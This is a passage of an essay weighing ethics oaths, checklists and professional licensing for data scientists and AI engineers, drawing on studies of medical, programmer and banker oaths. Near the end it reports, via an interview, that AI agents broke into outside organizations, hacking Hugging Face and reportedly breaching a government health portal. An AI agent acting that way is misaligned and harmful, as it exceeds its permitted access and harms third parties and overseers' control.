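Virginia Eubanks raised this objection soon after the San Francisco meeting. She had interviewed such families for her book *Automating Inequality*, and they told her that digital tools worsened bias and violated their basic rights. Eubanks agreed that data scientists should lead in writing their own code of ethics. But she thought the people targeted by the most punitive systems also had "valuable insight to offer", and that without it data scientists would miss chances to pursue social justice.

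Patients didn't write the Hippocratic oath either, but they can usually refuse treatment or find another doctor. Someone who applies for public benefits can't choose a different algorithm, which seems a good reason to give the applicant more say over the rules. The drafters did accept part of this point, since one draft principle would have had data scientists consult a community before setting up any large, passive collection of data there. This would have given people a voice in particular projects, though not in the code.

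Eubanks also wrote her own Oath of Digital Non-Harm, which opens much like Lasagna's. The person who takes it promises to:

- respect people as "experts in their own lives";
- build tools that remove obstacles between people and the resources they need;
- avoid compounding the disadvantages that racism, sexism, class prejudice and other forms of oppression have created;
- "design with history in mind", because the harm that follows from ignoring a long record of punishing the poor is predictable;
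- link databases to meet human needs and not to enable surveillance everywhere;
- refuse to collect data for its own sake, or to keep it "just because I can";
- put informed consent ahead of convenient design whenever the two conflict;
- design no system that "overturns an established legal right of the poor".

The last promise is the most useful because an outsider could check it. If the law entitles people to a hearing before they lose a benefit, a developer who builds software to cut them off automatically has broken the oath. Under Etzioni's oath, the developer would only have to consider whether the software was fair.

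Her oath doesn't fully answer her own objection, however. She drew on what the families had told her, but she wrote the text herself, and data scientists would still be the ones to interpret it.

### Checklists instead of oaths

In July 2018, a few weeks before the pledge appeared on the project's wiki, Patil came out against relying on oaths. *Of Oaths and Checklists*, which he wrote with Hilary Mason and Mike Loukides for O'Reilly, makes three objections besides the complaint that oaths are "one-shots":

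1. An oath's principles are too general. Doctors who meant to do no harm killed patients for centuries because they didn't know they should wash their hands.
2. An oath can give cover to people who do unethical work, since they can tell themselves that anyone who endorsed the oath must be ethical.
3. It does little to connect principles to practice. Promising to obtain informed consent is easy, but obtaining it from millions of internet users, or explaining to them what it means, is hard.

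Their alternative came from *The Checklist Manifesto*, a 2009 book by the surgeon Atul Gawande. Operating room staff know not to amputate the wrong leg or leave a sponge inside the patient, but people under stress still do both. A nurse or surgeon who has to tick a box after each step is less likely to forget one. Patil and his coauthors wrote that checklists had eliminated such mistakes "almost completely". In *Data's day of reckoning*, published the same month, Patil and colleagues made the safer claim that checklists reduce mistakes in surgery.

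Their 13 questions for data teams include whether the team has listed the ways people could attack or abuse the technology, whether it has explained clearly what users are consenting to, and whether people harmed by the results have any means of redress. Another is whether the team watches for model drift, which is when a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. The team would go through the list at the start of a project and again before every release. The authors deliberately kept it short. They thought the British government's workbook, with 46 questions that needed written answers, would keep developers from doing any ethical thinking.

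The handwashing story counts against checklists as much as oaths. A surgical checklist from 1800 would have left out handwashing because the doctors who wrote it wouldn't have known it mattered. Data scientists who don't know their model is unfair have the same problem.

Checking fairness is also harder than counting sponges, because two data scientists can disagree about whether training data are "fair and representative", while two nurses should get the same count. A tick from a hurried team leaves a record, but the record helps only if somebody looks at it later. One of the 13 questions, about what kind of consent the team needs, can't be answered with a tick.

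Eubanks might have noticed another gap in the list. Six of the 13 questions concern users, their consent or their data. Judges use the software that scores defendants, and military analysts use the drone software. The engineer could get the analysts' consent, secure their data and test that the software worked equally well for all of them without considering the people in the footage, whom those six questions don't cover. The question about redress does cover them, but none of the 13 addresses whether the team should build the software at all.

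A checklist also depends on values someone has already chosen. A question about error rates across groups makes sense only to a team that thinks unequal errors are wrong. The authors said their list covered most of what they had seen in data oaths, and they recommended the Community Principles as "a great start" for a group writing its own checklist. An oath or code could therefore state those values, and the checklist could remind people of them while they work.

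Evans Harris reprinted all 13 questions beside the project's principles in *Ethics & Opportunities*, a later set of slides. But she thought formal agreements about who may use shared data, and for what, would have more effect than a checklist. BrightHive sold systems of this kind, so she had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Still, such agreements have the advantage of binding organizations as well as their employees.

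Patil and his coauthors also wanted employers to let any member of a data team halt a release, as workers on a Toyota production line could stop the line by pulling a cord. They wanted team members to be able to escalate concerns without fear of retaliation. These changes would give employees what Patil had asked for in February, the power to object.

They still thought oaths had some value, mainly because the discussions people had while writing them had taught developers about algorithmic fairness and persuaded some that their work was not neutral. *Oaths and the ethics of automated data* similarly credits proposals for oaths with encouraging cultural change in the industry. Bloomberg claimed this kind of success at the 2019 anniversary. The organizers said data ethics had entered the mainstream "in large part" because of grassroots efforts, including their own, though the Cambridge Analytica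 scandal probably did more to bring that about.

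## Would an oath change what developers do?

The oaths proposed in 2018 would probably change little on their own. In experiments, people cheat somewhat less when they make a specific promise just before they are tempted. The AI oaths are general, and a developer would swear one only once, perhaps years before it mattered. Nobody appears to have tested an oath on AI developers, so the evidence comes from doctors, programmers, bankers and people playing games for small sums.

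### What doctors say

Medical oaths, the best-established of their kind, have a modest influence by doctors' own account. *The impact of medical school oaths and other professional codes of ethics* (Antiel, Curlin and colleagues, 2011) reported a survey of 1,032 practicing US physicians. Nearly 80 percent had taken part in an oath ceremony, according to American Medical News (2011), but only 26 percent said the oath had significantly influenced their practice or given them moral guidance. Over 90 percent cited their own sense of right and wrong, and 16 percent cited the American Medical Association's code of ethics, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Physicians rarely turn to medical oaths for ethical guidance*.

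Doctors may underestimate the oath's influence, since someone who absorbed its values in medical school could now experience them as personal conscience. The survey also doesn't show whether doctors who swore an oath behave better than those who didn't. But medicine is a favorable case for an oath, because long training and licensing also reinforce doctors' duties. AI developers would have much less to reinforce the promise.

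### Reading a code and making a promise

Reading a code of ethics doesn't seem to change programmers' decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a questionnaire with 11 dilemmas, most based on posts in an online forum for programmers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

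Seeing the code made no significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected official tests and cut pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

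This was a demanding test for the code, because the control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics. The samples were so small that the study could have missed a modest effect, and the questionnaire measured only what people said they would do. Nobody in the study promised anything, so it is better evidence about codes than about oaths. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to influence developers by giving them a text to read.

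Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the researchers asked whether they had recognized any news stories, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing to do so. Teaching developers about past disasters may therefore work better than teaching them principles, though students who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with.

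A promise seems to have some effect. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game. Players earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then reported their income and paid 35 percent of the reported amount as a tax, which went to the Red Cross. Anyone who underreported their income kept more. A control group took no oath, and everyone else saw one of 21 oaths, which they could accept by checking a box or retyping the words.

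On average, people who saw an oath reported 86.2 percent of their income, against 82.3 percent in the control group. Ten of the 21 oaths produced a statistically significant improvement. The table shows the results for some of them.

| What people promised | Average share of income reported | People who underreported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
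| To be honest when reporting their final income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| To be honest, understanding that the study forbids misreporting | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| To be honest, swearing on their honor | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| To be honest, in order to earn their fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The most effective oath named the specific behavior it covered, and it worked especially well when people had to retype it. Oaths that used solemn language about honor or appealed to trust, empathy or character were not clearly better than no oath. The ranking is uncertain because, after correction for multiple comparisons, no oath significantly outperformed the plain promise in the second row. Still, the pattern counts against oaths like Etzioni's, in which people mostly promise to remember and respect things.

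Timing is a bigger problem for an oath taken at graduation. People who took the oath immediately before reporting their income declared 87.4 percent of it, while those who took it before the sorting task, which had four rounds of at most 30 seconds each, declared 85.0 percent. The study didn't measure longer delays, but if a couple of minutes can weaken an oath slightly, it's hard to be confident in one that a developer took as a student.

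Players in the game also knew what they had earned, so they knew the right answer. A developer who has promised to consider fairness often has no such figure to check against. Honesty cost the players pennies, while a developer who refuses a project may lose a job.

Smaller studies found similarly mixed results. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56 to 41 percent when future managers could sign an oath to tell the truth, but the evidence for the overall drop was weak (p = 0.070). The oath reduced selfish lies much more than lies that benefited both the liar and the listener. This matters for AI because a developer's employer and customer may both gain from a product that harms someone else. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a small overall benefit across a series of studies, but in one of them the oath made people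 less honest.

### The Dutch bankers' oath

Since 2015, Dutch law has required every employee in the financial sector to swear or affirm that they will work ethically, balance the interests of everyone involved and make the customer's interests central. Employers arrange the ceremony, but an outside foundation can discipline bank employees who break the oath.

Weitzel and Kirchler tested how bankers who had taken the banker's oath behaved in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (2021). They sent professional auditors, posing as customers, to 201 bank branches. Each auditor wanted a car that cost €8,000, had €12,000 in savings and asked about a loan. Paying from savings would have been cheaper and left enough for emergencies, but a loan would have earned the bank money.

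In ordinary visits, 46.3 percent of advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. When the auditor began by asking what the banker's oath was for, the share fell to 29.9 percent. When the auditor instead asked how the bank protected its customers, without mentioning the oath, the share was 35.8 percent, but that drop was not statistically significant.

All the advisers had already sworn the oath, and there were no unsworn bankers to compare them with, so the experiment tested a reminder and not the oath itself. Nearly half of the advisers still favored a loan the customer didn't need, despite having promised to put customers first. The reminder mainly made advisers more neutral but did not change the average strength of their advice. Weitzel and Kirchler accept that surprise at the question may explain part of the result.

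The threat of punishment probably had little to do with it. The foundation ruled on only 59 cases from 2016 to 2019, though about 87,000 bank employees had taken the oath. Tom Loonen and Mark Rutgers surveyed bank employees and clients for *Swearing to be a Good Banker* (2017) and found that trust in the oath was not very high and that employees in particular opposed it.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to an AI developer's situation, because it involved real professionals whose employers stood to gain from bad advice. It suggests that a company with an oath should remind teams of it when they are deciding whether to release a product, much as a checklist would. But the Dutch adviser's customer was there in person to ask about the oath, while the people an AI system affects are rarely present when a team makes its decisions.

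### Is AI enough like medicine?

Schaun Wheeler, the data scientist who called codes "just words", also argued that data science lacks medicine's single purpose. Doctors broadly agree that they are trying to make patients healthy, but one data scientist may sell advertising while another studies climate change.

In 2022, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found researchers and technology professionals divided on whether an oath would change what developers do. Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the Bulletin that the analogy with medicine was "too impoverished" to guide AI research. John Nosta, a member of Google's health advisory board, thought an oath was more of a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution. He preferred to manage AI as societies manage fire, with laws and insurance.

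On the other side, Roozbeh Yousefzadeh, an AI researcher at Yale, called an oath "a necessity". Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist at Boston University and a visiting researcher at Google, supported oaths partly because AI developers have no license and may never meet the people most affected by their work. Those are good reasons to want some protection for those people, but the Dutch study suggests they also make an oath less likely to work.

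Even supporters disagreed about whether there should be one oath or many. Nikolas Siafakas, a physician in the University of Crete's computer science department, wanted a single universal oath because he thought it would make AI scientists' values more alike. This directly answers Wheeler, because on this view an oath could help create a common purpose. The investor Spiros Margaris thought nobody could define the ultimate oath and would allow as many versions as people could think of. His approach would be easier to start, but developers could then choose the least demanding oath.

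Wheeler's other objection was that the harms people complained about came from poor design more than bad intentions. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), by the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, gives an example that partly supports him. Developers built hundreds of AI tools for Covid-19 within months of the outbreak, and some hospitals used them on patients. One review that Sharma cites examined 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course and found none fit for clinical use. Reviewers blamed basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools, which a promise to do no harm wouldn't have corrected.

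Sharma thinks selling such unfinished tools to desperate hospitals was also an ethical failure. This seems right, and it means Wheeler's distinction is too sharp. An oath can't teach anyone to test a model, but a developer who took seriously a promise to admit ignorance might at least have told the hospital that the testing was inadequate.

### Workers and their employers

Executives at an AI company usually decide what to build, how long to test it and when to sell it. This supports the objection by Mannell, Fordyce and Jethani, in *Oaths and the ethics of automated data*, that an oath penalizes workers and spares companies. Patil's remark about hospital administrators who never took the doctors' oath raises the same problem.

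Managers could be required to swear an oath too. The Dutch required one of financial firms' board members in 2013, two years before they extended it to other employees. But an executive's oath has the same weaknesses as an engineer's, and it doesn't change what shareholders want.

Mannell and colleagues accepted that oaths might help change the industry's culture. If enough engineers expect each other to refuse certain work, an employer will find it harder to replace one who refuses. None of the experiments measured this effect, which would take years to appear. The potential for cultural change is probably the best argument for a voluntary oath, but it depends on many people taking the same oath, and the earlier pledges never showed that they could get enough people to do so.

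### Putting the oath in a contract

John Frank Weaver suggests that companies write an oath into their staff handbooks. This would work best against a careless or dishonest employee whom the company already wanted to stop. It might also help an engineer who refused to do questionable work the company had ordered, since she could point out that she was following the company's own rules, but she would have to argue this with the people who wrote them.

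The Dutch system avoids part of this difficulty because an outside body judges the complaints. Research funders could play a similar role in universities. D'Agostino describes a proposal for funders to require applicants to sign a statement on trustworthy AI, or to review projects themselves before paying for them. This would give the promise some force without a new law, but it would not affect companies that pay for their own research.

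### Licensing AI engineers

Sharma's own proposal is much more ambitious. She would allow only licensed engineers to build commercial AI products, and she sets out how the profession could get there:

1. Universities would make safety and ethics compulsory in AI degrees, as very few do now.
2. The federal government would create a licensing board, with members of the public as well as practitioners.
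3. The board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but Sharma leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the model should. Academic research and open-source work would not need a license.
4. The board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model is the manual that US psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, one edition of which took thousands of experts six years.
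5. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who fell short, and a professional tribunal could take away the engineer's license.
6. People harmed by bad engineering could sue for malpractice. US courts have refused to recognize such claims against programmers, largely because programming has no licenses or enforceable code.

Suppose a manager tells an engineer to release a medical model without checking its training data for bias. Under a voluntary oath, she can refuse, and the company can give the job to someone else. Under Sharma's system, the replacement would also need a license and risk losing it. This gives the engineer much more bargaining power, which is the main advantage of a license over an oath.

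Sharma repeated the proposal in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organizations. In an interview for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026), she said she had raised the possibility of "rogue AI" in her article but had not expected it so soon. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and had reportedly also breached an Australian government health portal and tried to get into the US Education Department's website.

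She stressed that engineers should be able to object to an order "without having to resign". She also said that a law requiring licenses would not be a quick fix, because professions develop when their members can meet, share information and learn from one another. That is harder when employers treat what they know as a trade secret. Sharma hopes a profession would break down some of this secrecy, but companies would presumably resist.

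Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care, because the field is new and its members don't agree on what good practice is. Sharma answers that these are reasons to create a profession, which would force the field to mature. Her answer is convincing for routine work such as checking training data, where engineers already know much of what can go wrong. It is less convincing for an agent that breaks into other systems, because a tribunal would have to decide what a competent engineer would have done to prevent it, and there may be no accepted answer.

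The agents' break-ins also raise a question about Sharma's exemption for research. She exempted laboratory researchers from the license because they are not building systems for the public, and compared them to physicians who study new treatments but don't see patients. But an agent that can use the internet may harm outsiders while its developers are still testing it, so a license required only for the commercial product would come too late.

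Critics of licensing also worry that established professionals will use it to keep out competitors and raise their own pay. Putting members of the public on the board, as Sharma proposes, should help, though they would depend on the engineers for technical advice. A US license would not bind developers abroad. Sharma told Gosier that American companies wouldn't slow down unless rival countries agreed to do the same, since Chinese models were comparably powerful. Foreign competition would also make it hard to pass a strict licensing law.

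A license would not necessarily help the engineer who objects to working on drone footage. She could refuse only if the profession's standards prohibited the project, so the licensing board would have to settle the argument about military work that the oaths avoid.

Very little of this plan depends on anyone taking an oath. According to *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023*, 85 percent of the U.K. public believe their own doctors have sworn the oath, but doctors don't need to swear it to get a license, and the General Medical Council has no data on who has. The Council relies on its own published standards instead. If AI engineers had comparable standards and could lose their licenses for breaking them, an oath would be mostly ceremonial.

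### New oaths and a promise by companies

Others have returned to the simpler idea of a personal pledge. In 2025 the surgeon Dana Suskind proposed a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and an Oxford Oath is in draft. Both would face the same problems of timing and enforcement as the 2018 oaths.

In 2026 the heads of AI companies instead signed an accord with the White House, which Gosier describes as a self-policing agreement. The promise therefore rests with the firms that control budgets and release dates, as Mannell and colleagues thought the responsibility should. However, a company that polices itself also judges whether it has complied, and Weaver's handbook oath has the same weakness. An engineer who thought her employer was breaking the accord would still need protection before she could safely say so.
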